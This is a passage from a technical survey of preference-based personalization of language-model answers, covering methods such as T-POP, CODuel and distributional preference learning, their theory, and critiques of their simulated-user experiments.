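3. It writes the second answer alongside the first, adding a bonus to tokens that would make the comparison more informative.
4. The user reads both answers and picks one.
5. T-POP refits the network to all the picks so far.

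T-POP refits the network using the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with the network's reward in place of a weighted sum of features, and a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. The network takes an embedding of the text as input and has one hidden layer of 1,024 units. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, it has about a million weights, which are fit to at most 100 picks. Refitting can run in the background while the user asks the next question, with T-POP using the old reward until the new one is ready.

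Once the user has made enough choices, T-POP freezes the network and gives each later question only one greedy answer, based on the final reward. If the user's taste changes after that, the reward won't be updated.

### The bonus for uncertainty

The second answer should be good enough to have a chance of winning but different enough to teach the network something. Random variety isn't enough, because two answers can use different words and be equally concise. The bonus therefore favours differences that earlier comparisons haven't tested:

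bonus(v) = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where g = ∇r(second text + v) − ∇r(first text)

The gradient ∇r has one number for each weight in the network, which is how much the reward would change if that weight increased slightly. If two texts have the same gradient, small adjustments to the weights change both rewards equally, so a choice between the texts doesn't help determine which way to adjust the weights. V records the differences between texts so far, and its inverse shrinks the bonus for differences that have come up often.

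The arithmetic is easier when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because its gradient is then the feature vector. Suppose the features are worked examples and length, and V starts at 1 for each. If the two texts have differed by 1 in length eight times and never in examples, V is 9 for length and 1 for examples. A token that makes the texts differ by 1 in length gets a bonus of √(1/9), or about 0.33, while one that makes them differ by 1 in examples gets a bonus of 1. T-POP multiplies the bonus by ω and by 0.5 before adding it to the score. Because the bonus is larger for examples, the second answer will tend to include one.

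With a million weights, the full V would have about a trillion entries. T-POP keeps only the entries on the diagonal, one per weight.

The algorithm also updates V after every token, although the user makes only one choice per pair. A pair of 128-token answers, the longest in the experiments, can therefore add 128 differences to V for a single choice. The bonus shrinks as if the user had compared the two unfinished answers after every token.

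### Does the theory cover text built token by token?

T-POP relies on two sets of theorems, each covering only part of the method. The first comes from *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which uses a neural network to estimate utilities that needn't be a weighted sum of features. Like UserAlign, its algorithm compares the current favourite with an optimistically chosen challenger. The paper proves that the algorithm's average regret per round falls towards zero under certain conditions, including that the comparisons don't keep varying in too many new ways.

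The proof also requires a very wide network, and its error bound includes an allowance for networks that are too narrow. For a network like T-POP's after 100 picks, this allowance is about 3,000 times an unspecified constant. The proof assumes that the true utilities lie between −1 and 1, so with an allowance this large, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network of this size.

T-POP also defines an arm differently from Verma and colleagues, who assume a finite list of complete options. Their algorithm checks every option before choosing a pair. T-POP could write about 10²⁰⁵ different answers with 40 candidate tokens at each of 128 places. At each step it checks only the candidates for the next token, so it will miss an excellent answer that starts with an unpromising word.

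The second set of theorems does deal with text built token by token. Shin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment*, proved that regret can grow in proportion to the length of the text and the square root of the number of rounds. However, their algorithm learns from noisy scores, not from comparisons. It also requires a linear utility and "diminishing distance with more commons", which means roughly that two texts become closer in utility as they share more tokens. A joke can break this last assumption, because the same punchline may be funny after one opening and make no sense after another, so adding it to both moves their utilities further apart.

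Neither result covers a neural network that learns from comparisons and steers text token by token. T-POP's network also has to score unfinished answers, even though the user judges finished ones, and neither result deals with this mismatch. For example, the network might learn that a user likes answers with a clear conclusion, but that doesn't help much in choosing the third token.

### What the experiments found

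Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on three open models (Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) with questions from the HelpSteer, TruthfulQA, UltraChat and Personal Preference Eval data sets. They tried four tastes in answers: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. GPT-4o simulated the user for 100 rounds. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, then scored how well the final answers matched the taste.

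The strongest competitor was AMULET (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), in which the user types a preference instead of choosing between answers. AMULET compares the probability of each token with and without that preference in the prompt, then exaggerates the difference. The table shows scores from ArmoRM, averaged over the four tastes and four data sets.

| Model | No guidance | Preference in the prompt | AMULET | T-POP | T-POP's gain over AMULET |
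|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.415 | 0.498 | 19.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.410 | 0.525 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.345 | 0.365 | 0.533 | 0.535 | 0.5% |

Overall, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than AMULET. Most of this lead comes from AMULET doing poorly on two of the three models, since T-POP's scores are similar on all three. On Llama, two of AMULET's published averages are higher than the actual averages of its individual scores. Correcting them raises T-POP's lead on that model, but only to 2.4%.

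T-POP learned quickly. In a test on one data set, using Llama and a preference for concise answers, it scored 0.56 after five choices by the user, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end of training. AMULET scored 0.67 in the same test without asking the user to compare anything.

T-POP's score after 20 picks clearly depended on how it wrote the second answer. It scored 0.64 with its own bonus and 0.57 when it chose the second answer's tokens more randomly, though still guided by the reward. It scored 0.53 with a bonus for tokens the language model was unsure about, which can include choices the user doesn't care about, such as which of two synonyms to use. It scored 0.51 when the unguided model wrote the second answer at random.

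T-POP takes about 23 seconds to write an answer, twice as long as AMULET. A user who completed all 100 rounds would wait at least 39 minutes and read 200 answers.

### How much comes from the user's picks?

The conference version of the paper has the same main results as the 2025 preprint but adds several tests. In one of them, the researchers reversed some of the picks at random before training the network:

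| Intended share of picks reversed | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.656 |
| 30% | 0.649 |
| 50% | 0.610 |
| 70% | 0.553 |
| 90% | 0.493 |
| Network not trained at all | 0.451 |

Qu and colleagues interpret this as robustness to moderate noise, and the small drop at 30% supports that interpretation. The result at 50% is harder to explain. With half the picks reversed at random, the picks no longer indicate whether the user likes concise answers, so the network should have nothing to learn. It still achieved more than three quarters of the improvement it got from accurate picks. With 90% of the picks reversed, the network should have learned to avoid concise answers, but it scored higher than an untrained network.

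Even the untrained network beat the unguided model, which scored 0.39 in what appears to be the same setting. A good part of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than the user's taste. Training on almost any picks may push the model towards text that ArmoRM scores highly. A single unusual run could also explain one of these scores, but probably not the whole pattern. A simple check would be to train the network for one taste and score its answers for the opposite one.

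### Could the user just type the preference?

Each of the four tastes is a single word, so a real user could put it in the prompt. Doing so hardly improves ArmoRM's scores. The result was very different when GPT-4o judged each method's answers against the unguided model's. The table shows how often each method won, averaged over the three models and three of the data sets.

| Taste | Preference in the prompt | AMULET | T-POP |
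|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| Verbose | 87% | 86% | 94% |
| Concise | 88% | 85% | 88% |
| Uplifting | 86% | 94% | 96% |

For concise answers, typing the preference worked as well as 100 rounds of comparisons. T-POP did better for the other tastes, but a narrow win counts the same as a clear one, so these figures don't show how much better its answers were. The tests of length are also rather artificial, because the limit of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, leaves little room for a verbose answer.

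GPT-4o had both supplied the picks and judged the results, so the researchers repeated one comparison with two other judges. GPT-4o gave T-POP a win rate of 97.4% and prompting with a typed preference 97.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them 98% and 73%, and Qwen3-235B gave them 91% and 81%. T-POP's advantage over prompting depends heavily on the judge. All three judges put AMULET's win rate within one percentage point of T-POP's.

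The steered models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. Larger, newer models probably follow preferences that users type more reliably, which would leave less for T-POP to improve.

None of these experiments tests a taste that the user can't describe. The closest are three mixed tastes, such as "academic and accessible", where a user has to balance two qualities. On these, T-POP averaged 0.559 and AMULET, which was given the taste in words, averaged 0.556. The tie shows that T-POP can learn such a taste from picks, but GPT-4o had the same description when it made those picks.

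### How consistent is a simulated user?

T-POP was not tested with people. Mao and colleagues also used only simulated users and leave tests with people to future work. One of their simulated users chooses answers by their word overlap with a reference text. Under their formula, this user would choose an exact copy of the text only 73% of the time over an answer that shared no words with it. For *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August collected 550 conversations with people and thousands of human judgments. They found weaknesses at every stage of personalization they studied, from identifying a user's characteristics to using them in an answer.

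A language model can fail as a stand-in for a person if its judgments contradict each other, and this can be tested without comparing it with a person. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for such contradictions, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Each model read a description of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and then answered questions about that person's preferences in dollars. Each model answered all 300 questions 15 times so that the researchers could separate lasting contradictions from random variation.

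Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay at most $500 for a flight that costs $400 and at most $380 for one that costs $300. The first flight is worth $100 more than its price and the second $80 more. To be consistent with these estimates, the model's answer to the second kind of question must be that the second flight's price would have to fall by $20.

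No model was consistent across all the questions. The researchers divided each model's answers into nine groups, one for each description, and looked for a set of utilities that could explain the answers in each group. They ruled out any such set for all nine groups in five of the models, and for four of the groups in Qwen 3.6 27B. Even with the best-fitting utilities, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

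The two kinds of question gave measurably different results for 42% to 88% of the pairs of offers, depending on the model. Most of these differences were in the size of a preference, not its direction. In 2% to 12.5% of the pairs, however, the model clearly favoured one offer under one kind of question and the other offer under the other kind. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, at 6 in 48 pairs. The models were also inconsistent when the researchers compared two offers directly and then through an intermediate offer, but this rarely changed which offer the model preferred.

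The audit has no human data, so it can't show whether people would have contradicted themselves less. It also measures prices rather than choices between answers. Deciding which of two answers is more concise is easier than pricing a hotel room, and GPT-4o always received the question in the same form, so it was probably more consistent in T-POP's tests than the audited models were. But its task was very narrow, because it was told to judge only the chosen quality and ignore how good the answers were in general. A person who likes short answers, by contrast, will usually reject one that is short and wrong.

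## CODuel: using earlier users' choices to learn a new user's taste

T-POP and UserAlign learn each new user's preferences from scratch, even if thousands of people have already made similar choices. Puech and colleagues propose CODuel, which starts from what earlier users chose. They test it on TutorDuel, a benchmark that simulates a tutoring chatbot. Students arrive one at a time, ask 24 questions each and never return. For each question, the chatbot picks two of six teaching styles (a rigorous proof, worked examples, guiding questions, an analogy, a cheat sheet or numbered steps), and the student chooses between the two answers. The chatbot has no data when the first student arrives.

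The questions ask for definitions, calculations and reasons why something is true. Each one ends with a hint about the student's needs, such as "I need a line I can quote in an exam." A separate model rates how well each style suits the question. A student's taste consists of seven weights, one for each style and one for how closely the student's choices follow those ratings.

### Why 24 questions are not enough

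Six styles make 15 pairs, so identifying the best pair for a student takes log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits. A student who picks the better answer 73% of the time supplies at most 0.16 bits per choice, or 3.8 bits in 24 choices. A chatbot that starts with no prior knowledge might therefore learn which two styles to show only as the student is leaving. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient may try only a few treatments.

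Latent bandits shorten the search by assuming that each person belongs to one of a few types. With four equally common types, identifying a person's type takes only 2 bits of information. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) uses old records to learn how each type responds to each option, so the system only has to work out the new user's type. The bound on regret then grows with the square root of the number of types instead of the number of options. But if the predicted rewards for each type are wrong by up to 0.05, the bound rises by 0.1 in every round, however long the session lasts.

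The types can also be too rigid. Two patients with the same illness may rank the treatments identically but rate them differently, because one tolerates pain better. Mwai and colleagues therefore define a type only by how its members rank the options. *Leveraging Offline Data in Linear Latent Bandits* (2024) replaces separate types with a continuous range.

Another algorithm, COLDB, finds groups of similar users while the system runs (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*). It starts with every user linked to every other, cuts a link when two users' estimated weights differ too much, and pools the choices of users who are still connected. The main term in its bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of groups. With 200 users in five groups, that term is about six times smaller than if the algorithm learned about each user separately.

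COLDB assumes that everyone in a group has identical tastes, that the groups are clearly different and that users keep coming back. A student who comes only once may not make enough choices to show which group they belong to. When Puech and colleagues gave COLDB 20 choices from each simulated user, it did little better than a single model for everyone. With 80 choices each and suitable settings, it could separate two types of user.

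### A starting point that leaves room for strangers

CODuel doesn't assign students to fixed groups. It describes the population as a mixture of patterns, each of which is a bell curve over the seven weights. A pattern has a centre, such as "likes worked examples and dislikes proofs", and a spread, which shows how much students who fit the pattern still differ. This mixture is the prior for the next student:

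prior = λ × broad bell curve + (1 − λ) × mixture of learned patterns

The broad bell curve favours no style and covers students unlike any before them. Its share, λ, is always at least 20 / (20 + n), where n is the number of completed sessions. λ starts at 100%, can fall to 50% after 20 sessions, and is still at least 5% after 349.

CODuel refits the patterns after every session:

1. It works out how well each pattern explains each past student's choices, and divides the student among the patterns accordingly.
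2. It refits each pattern by logistic regression, counting each student's choices in proportion to that student's share in the pattern.
3. If the broad curve explains some student better than any pattern does, it can start a new pattern from that student. It drops patterns whose shares add up to less than one student.

Each choice in a new session changes both the probabilities of the patterns and the estimated weights within each pattern. A student's estimated weights can therefore start out typical of students who love worked examples and end up different from any earlier student's.

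CODuel also uses past sessions to learn a correction, shared by all students, to the ratings from the model that rates the styles. The correction is useful because that model may, for example, detect a request for a proof more reliably than a need for reassurance.

### Looking one choice ahead

When CODuel relies on the population, it chooses each pair by adding up two costs:

score = expected regret now + h × expected regret per question after this choice

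Here h is the number of questions left, and regret is strong regret, which counts the shortfall of both answers. For each possible pick, CODuel computes the updated belief about the user's taste and the pair it would then show. Future questions are unknown, so it averages over the 16 most recent ones. It shows the pair with the lowest score. This is a knowledge-gradient rule, under which information counts only if it improves later decisions.

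Suppose a student asks just two questions and is equally likely to love proofs or to dislike them. The utilities are the same for both questions:

| Style | Student who loves proofs | Student who dislikes proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 5 | 0 |
| Worked example | 3 | 3 |
| Numbered steps | 3 | 3 |

A greedy rule, which considers only the current question, shows the worked example and the numbered steps. This pair has a regret of 4 for the student who loves proofs and 0 for the other, or 2 on average. Neither student prefers either answer, so the pick reveals nothing. The second question has the same expected regret, for a total of 4.

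The look-ahead rule shows the proof and the worked example first. This pair has a regret of 2 for the student who loves proofs and 3 for the other student, or 2.5 on average. But the student who loves proofs picks the proof 88% of the time, and the other student picks it only 5% of the time. If the student picks the proof, the probability that they love proofs rises to 95%, and the best pair for the second question is the same one, with an expected regret of 2.05. If the student picks the worked example, the probability falls to 11%, and the best pair is the worked example and the numbered steps, with an expected regret of 0.44. The second question has an average regret of 1.19, so the total is 3.69 instead of 4.

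The rule becomes greedy on the last question because the user's pick can't improve any later decisions. On the first of 24 questions, it will choose a much worse pair if the user's pick could improve the 23 that follow.

### When to ignore earlier students

The population can mislead if the next student has nothing in common with it. CODuel therefore also runs a second learner, which starts from the broad bell curve and uses only the current student's choices. Before each pick, both learners predict it. For each past session, CODuel calculates ℓ, the log-likelihood of the population's predictions minus that of the second learner. It lets the population choose the pairs only if

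average of ℓ > 0.5 × standard error of ℓ

and at least eight sessions are complete. Otherwise, the second learner chooses them. Half a standard error is weak evidence. If neither learner had any real advantage, the average would pass this test about 31% of the time by chance alone.

### What even a perfect tutor would pay

The chatbot must show two different answers, so some regret remains even if it knows the student's taste perfectly. In the example, this regret is 2 per question for the student who loves proofs. Puech and colleagues call the total over all questions the floor. On their three test groups, the floor is about a quarter of the regret from random pairs. The chatbot incurs this regret on all 24 questions because it asks for a comparison each time. T-POP stops incurring it once it shows only one answer per question.

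The benchmark score leaves out this unavoidable part:

score = 100 × (regret of random pairs − regret of the method) / (regret of random pairs − floor)

Random pairs score 0, and a tutor that always showed the student's two best styles would score 100. No real method can reach 100, because it would have to know each student's taste before the first choice. The linear oracle, which uses the best seven weights for each student in hindsight, is a more realistic reference.

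### Results on new students

Each of the three test groups has 350 arrivals. In the first, the arrivals follow eight new handwritten profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline or a first-year student who is lost. In the other two, every student is different. Composite students combine seven traits, such as tone and preferred length, and Quirky students also have two oddities, such as disliking numbered lists.

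| Method | Eight new profiles | Composite | Quirky |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| CODuel's second learner alone (no transfer) | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CoLSTIM (learns each student separately) | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| HierTS (learns a population average) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| COLDB (groups similar students) | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each student, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
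| Linear oracle | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel ranks first in all three groups, and the second-best method varies by group. With new random samples of students, CODuel led COLDB by an average of 6 points for Composite students and 8 points for Quirky students.

In the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 1 means that the student picks the better answer 73% of the time. In these units, the combined shortfall of the two answers for the eight new profiles averaged 2.9 per question with random pairs and 1.9 with CODuel. Knowing every student perfectly would have reduced it to 0.7.

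CODuel scores a little over half as much as the oracle. Most of the oracle's score comes from knowing which two styles a student likes in general, since the best fixed pair for each student scores 66 to 76. Adapting the pair to each question adds only 9 to 15 points.

Early students benefit less from the method than later ones. Regret above the floor was 14% to 16% lower than without transfer for the first quarter of students, and 27% to 31% lower for the last quarter. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) offers a possible remedy. It uses a language model to supply the prior from whatever is known about the user, so the system needs no earlier choices. Short sessions can also limit the benefit. On the students researchers used to develop CODuel, the gain was at least 28% in nearly every setting they tried, but it fell to as little as 6% when students chose less consistently and asked only a few questions.

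### Exploring matters less than a good starting point

The look-ahead rule makes surprisingly little difference. On the development students, replacing it with the greedy rule raised regret above the floor by 0.5%, which could be chance. The same change raised it by 3.9% for the eight new profiles, lowered it by 1.4% for Composite students and had no clear effect for Quirky students. Removing the learned population had a much larger effect, raising regret above the floor by 29% to 31%.

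Two rules that explore more than CODuel did worse on the development students. Thompson sampling over the learned patterns had 22% more regret above the floor than CODuel, and an optimistic rule had 13% more. Both rules treat one pattern as true and show the two styles ranked highest under it, so the student gets two poor answers whenever that pattern is wrong.

A chatbot that must show two different answers every time gets a comparison from every question, even with a greedy rule. This is probably why looking ahead gains so little. The system learned nothing from the greedy pair in the example because both students were indifferent between the two answers, but that can't happen often with six styles and changing questions.

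Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, found much the same with a different kind of question. Their method, CAPE, asks a user directly how much they care about a quality, such as humour or formal definitions. It then uses correlations from earlier users to predict how much this user cares about qualities it hasn't asked about. Without those correlations, its answers were hardly better than answers for an average user, no matter how many questions it asked. Five adaptively chosen questions did only as well as six random ones. These users were simulated too.

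The exact shape of CODuel's population matters less than its spread. A single bell curve with a learned spread did 7% worse than the mixture for the eight new profiles and slightly better for the other two groups. But regret above the floor rose by between 9% and 30% when one narrow type replaced the mixture.

### The danger of being read as typical

A narrow prior does harm because it takes many choices to overcome. Suppose earlier students had an average weight of 1 on worked examples, and a new student's true weight is −1. After 14 comparisons, the student's own choices give an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 0.6. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined estimate is still +0.6, which wrongly implies that the student likes worked examples, more than halfway through the session. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the combined estimate is about −0.5.

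This happened to the methods that learn a population average. HierTS and a similar method, Meta-TS, both scored 23 for the eight new profiles, while learning each student from scratch scored 30. The researchers also tested a reference method that knew the eight development profiles exactly and worked out which of them a student resembled. It scored 54 on students with those profiles but only 23 on the eight new ones, which was also worse than learning from scratch.

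An average works better when users are more alike. In CAPE's tests, answers for the average user achieved 72% to 82% of the improvement possible with full knowledge of each person's preferences, and CAPE achieved 77% to 87%. In TutorDuel, the fixed pair that had suited the development students best scored only 5 to 22 with new students.

A good average result can also hide poor results for people with rare tastes. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared three existing models that predict individual users' choices. On one benchmark, the models were right about 87% to 89% of the time for users with common preferences, but only 70%, 50% and 34% of the time for users with rare ones. Since 34% is worse than chance, it suggests that the third model was predicting the majority's taste. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves a theorem about an extreme case in recommender systems. If the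 system explores too little and the majority and minority like different things, everyone in the majority gets their favourite item, and the minority gets popular items they don't like.

The gap can be narrowed. Zhao and colleagues trained a specialist model for each group and then taught a single model to imitate all of them. This raised accuracy for the rare group to 75% without reducing it for the common one, but the training data had to show each person's group. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts users into prototypes. Its accuracy is 65.2% when every prototype has equal weight and 65.3% when every choice has equal weight. These figures don't measure how well it works for someone who fits none of its prototypes.

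CODuel's gate guards against the harm of transferring information between users who have nothing in common. In a numerical simulation of such users, CODuel's regret above the floor was within 1% of the result without transfer. Removing the gate made it 13% higher, and rival methods that share information between users raised it by 48% to 207%. On TutorDuel's three test groups, where students do have things in common, removing the gate made no clear difference or helped slightly, so keeping it worsens performance very little.

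But the gate is based on the population as a whole, so if earlier choices help with most students, it stays open even for a student they mislead. That student has to rely on the broad bell curve, which may make up as little as 5% of the prior by the end. Suppose each of this student's picks has a 50% chance under the broad curve and a 27% chance under the dominant pattern. The broad curve then becomes the more probable explanation after five such picks.

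TutorDuel hardly tests this danger. CODuel scored between 29 and 61 on the eight new profiles and beat CoLSTIM, the best of the other methods on them, on all eight. But each profile accounted for about an eighth of the arrivals, so most students came after several others exactly like them. Every Composite or Quirky student is unique, but their traits come from short lists that all students share. None of the three groups includes a student whose tastes are rare in every respect.

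### How much simulated students can show

All the students are simulated. The language model gpt-6-luna received a student's profile, a question and two answers, and chose between the answers on the student's behalf. The utilities used to calculate regret also came from this model's choices, so a high score means that CODuel learned which answers the model chooses for such students.

Two of the authors judged 204 of these comparisons without seeing the model's choices. The model's choices matched theirs 74% and 73% of the time, while the two authors agreed with each other 70% of the time. This supports using the model as a stand-in for a careful reader of the profiles. It is weaker evidence about students, since neither author was a student of the kind described and one had written the profiles. Both were also guessing which answer somebody else would like, which is a different task from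 choosing for themselves.

The ranking, at least, doesn't depend on using one particular model to make the choices. With a second model, CODuel scored 59, 55 and 53 in the three groups, against 45, 44 and 40 for the best rival in each.

The simulated students' profiles also stay fixed for all 24 questions, and the model judges each comparison without memory of the earlier ones. A real student might want an analogy when a topic is new and a proof an hour later, and fixed weights can't represent that change.

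Puech and colleagues do not prove a bound on CODuel's regret or on how much earlier students' choices can harm a later student. A change in the population could be a problem, for example if a course for engineers starts to attract historians. The learned patterns would adapt as new sessions came in, but the gate averages over every session since the start. After 300 sessions in which the population helped, it could take about as many in which it did equal harm to close the gate.

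## One user in two situations: when the fitted score ranks answers wrongly

A system can rank answers wrongly even after unlimited, sincere choices from a user if those choices depend on something the system can't observe. Suppose a user often chooses between a short answer, A, and a thorough one, B. The user likes A slightly more when in a hurry, but likes B far more when there is time to read.

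| Situation | Share of the time | Utility of A | Utility of B | The user picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 60% | 1 | 0.9 | A |
| Has time | 40% | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 | A in 60% of comparisons |

The user never makes a mistake, and A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives A a utility that is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, higher than B's. A system that chooses answers by this fit will always show A, although always showing B would give the user a much higher average utility. More comparisons would not correct the ranking, because they would only narrow the uncertainty around 0.41.

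The ranking is wrong because the comparisons record how often the user prefers each answer, but not how strongly. The user's mistakes can help correct this. If the user follows the Bradley–Terry formula in each situation with β = 1, the hurried choices are nearly random, so A wins only 42% of the comparisons and B gets the higher score. A gets the higher score only if β is above 16, which means the hurried user picks the slightly better answer at least 83% of the time.

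*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model, such as the day of the week, the annotator's instructions, or who is choosing. In one of its examples, a college admissions chatbot learns from its users' choices whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer other information, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant, even though it matters a great deal to the rest.

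### Why the fit follows the Borda score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the system shows every pair equally often and has unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda score (average win rate). This holds whatever the hidden context is.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in one option's utility can't improve the likelihood. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that utility is the option's actual wins minus the wins the model predicts, so the two must be equal:

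Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

Here û is the fitted utility, σ is the logistic function, and p(a, c) is the true chance that the user picks a over c. Both sums run over every option c, including a itself, which adds ½ to each side. The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every option, and the right side increases with a's Borda score, so the option with the higher Borda score has the higher fitted utility.

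With only two answers, the Borda score is the win rate. With three, the fit can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from the paper, answer A is worth 10 in 60% of situations and 0 in the rest, B is worth 3 in 90% of situations and 1 in the rest, and C is always worth 2. Their average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time, so the answer with the higher average wins most of the time in every pair. But the Borda scores are 0.60 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.25 for C, so the fit puts B first.

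No fitting method can solve this in general. Suppose A is always worth 0, and B is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. B's average is 1, so B is better. Now suppose B is instead equally likely to be worth 1 or −3. Its average is −1, so A is better. A consistent user picks B half the time in both situations, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the choices alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this impossibility result to users who make random errors, for any formula in which the chance of a choice changes smoothly with the utility gap.

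The fitted score still ranks answers correctly in some common cases. If one answer is better in every situation, it beats everything the other answer beats, so its Borda score is higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on this kind of agreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the ranking follows average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. The hurried user doesn't meet this condition because A's utility varies by 1 between situations and B's by only 0.1.

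### Learning a range of utilities

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance of a choice is

P(user picks A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed levels of utility.

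This doesn't correct the ranking of the two answers in the example. A win rate of 60% means the fraction inside the brackets is 0.25, so A still has the higher mean. With only these two answers, the choices also can't show which one varies more, because the variances enter the formula only as a sum. With many answers that share features, the method can find those whose results vary in ways the features don't explain.

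The designer can then detect that something is missing by looking for a low r², which is the share of all the variation in utility that comes from differences between answers. The researchers tested this on a public data set in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness choices and 0.77 on the harmlessness choices, but only 0.53 when the two were combined without labels.

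They also tested whether the estimated ranges could make a model safer. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and measured how often each scoring model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. An answer's cautious score is the utility it has a 99% chance of exceeding, according to its estimated range.

| Scoring model, trained on the combined choices | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
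|---|---|---|
| One utility per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range made the models slightly worse on jailbreaks until the researchers also made them cautious. Caution makes sense when the worst case is a harmful answer. It would also favour B in the example if the system somehow knew that B is never worth less than 0.9. But a cautious system would avoid any answer that a user loves in one situation and dislikes in another, such as a joke.

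Later work mostly tries to separate the situations. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models and weights them according to the user's prompt. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats conflicting preferences as separate goals and looks for behaviour that can't be made better for one goal without making it worse for another.

Comparisons between two answers may not be enough to find these situations. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for having users choose among three. Suppose one user ranks the answers A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. Another user ranks them B, A, C half the time and C, A, B the other half. For both users, every comparison between two answers comes out 50:50. But when they pick the best of all three, the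 first user never picks B and the second never picks A. Choices among three still don't show how strong each preference is.

Shirali and colleagues suggest a less demanding partial fix, recording which choices came from the same person. If two choices share a hidden context, how they vary together shows how much preferences differ between contexts, and this information can help correct part of the fit's error. For a single user, two choices from the same sitting could serve the same purpose.

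### The ranking depends on which pairs the user saw

If one set of utilities really does explain the choices, it doesn't matter which pairs the system shows, as long as the comparisons link all the options and there are enough of them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what happens when no such utilities exist. They proved that the Bradley–Terry fit minimises

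Σ (share of comparisons that used the pair) × D(true chance, fitted chance)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probabilities that is zero when they are equal. The result is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth, but the pairs that the user saw most often count most towards what is "closest".

Take the search rankers from earlier, where A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. The table could equally describe one user whose ranking changes with the situation. These are the fitted utilities, with A's set to zero:

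| Pairs shown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0 | 0.62 | −0.71 |
| Only A with B and A with C | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

If every pair is shown equally often, B comes first, and the fit predicts that B beats A 65% of the time, when the true figure is 49%. If every duel includes A, A comes first. That fit matches A against B and A against C exactly, but it gives B a 50% chance of beating C. If the duels that include A are split evenly between B and C, A stays first only if fewer than about 1.2% of all duels are between B and C.

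A dueling bandit shows some pairs more often than others. RUCB increasingly shows pairs that include its champion, and UserAlign includes its current favourite in every comparison, so both collect data more like the second row. This doesn't affect RUCB's own conclusions, because it keeps a separate win rate for each pair. But UserAlign fits utilities to the pairs it selected, and anyone who later fits a Bradley–Terry model to a bandit's records is also using pairs the bandit selected. In both cases, the system's early guesses influence which preference the fitted model estimates.

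Even a small change in the mix of pairs can change which answer the fit ranks highest. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user gives three answers utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. If the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the data and the other two are equally common, the fit ranks the second answer highest. If the third answer makes up 4%, the fit ranks the first answer highest. The same effect occurs in direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate scoring model.

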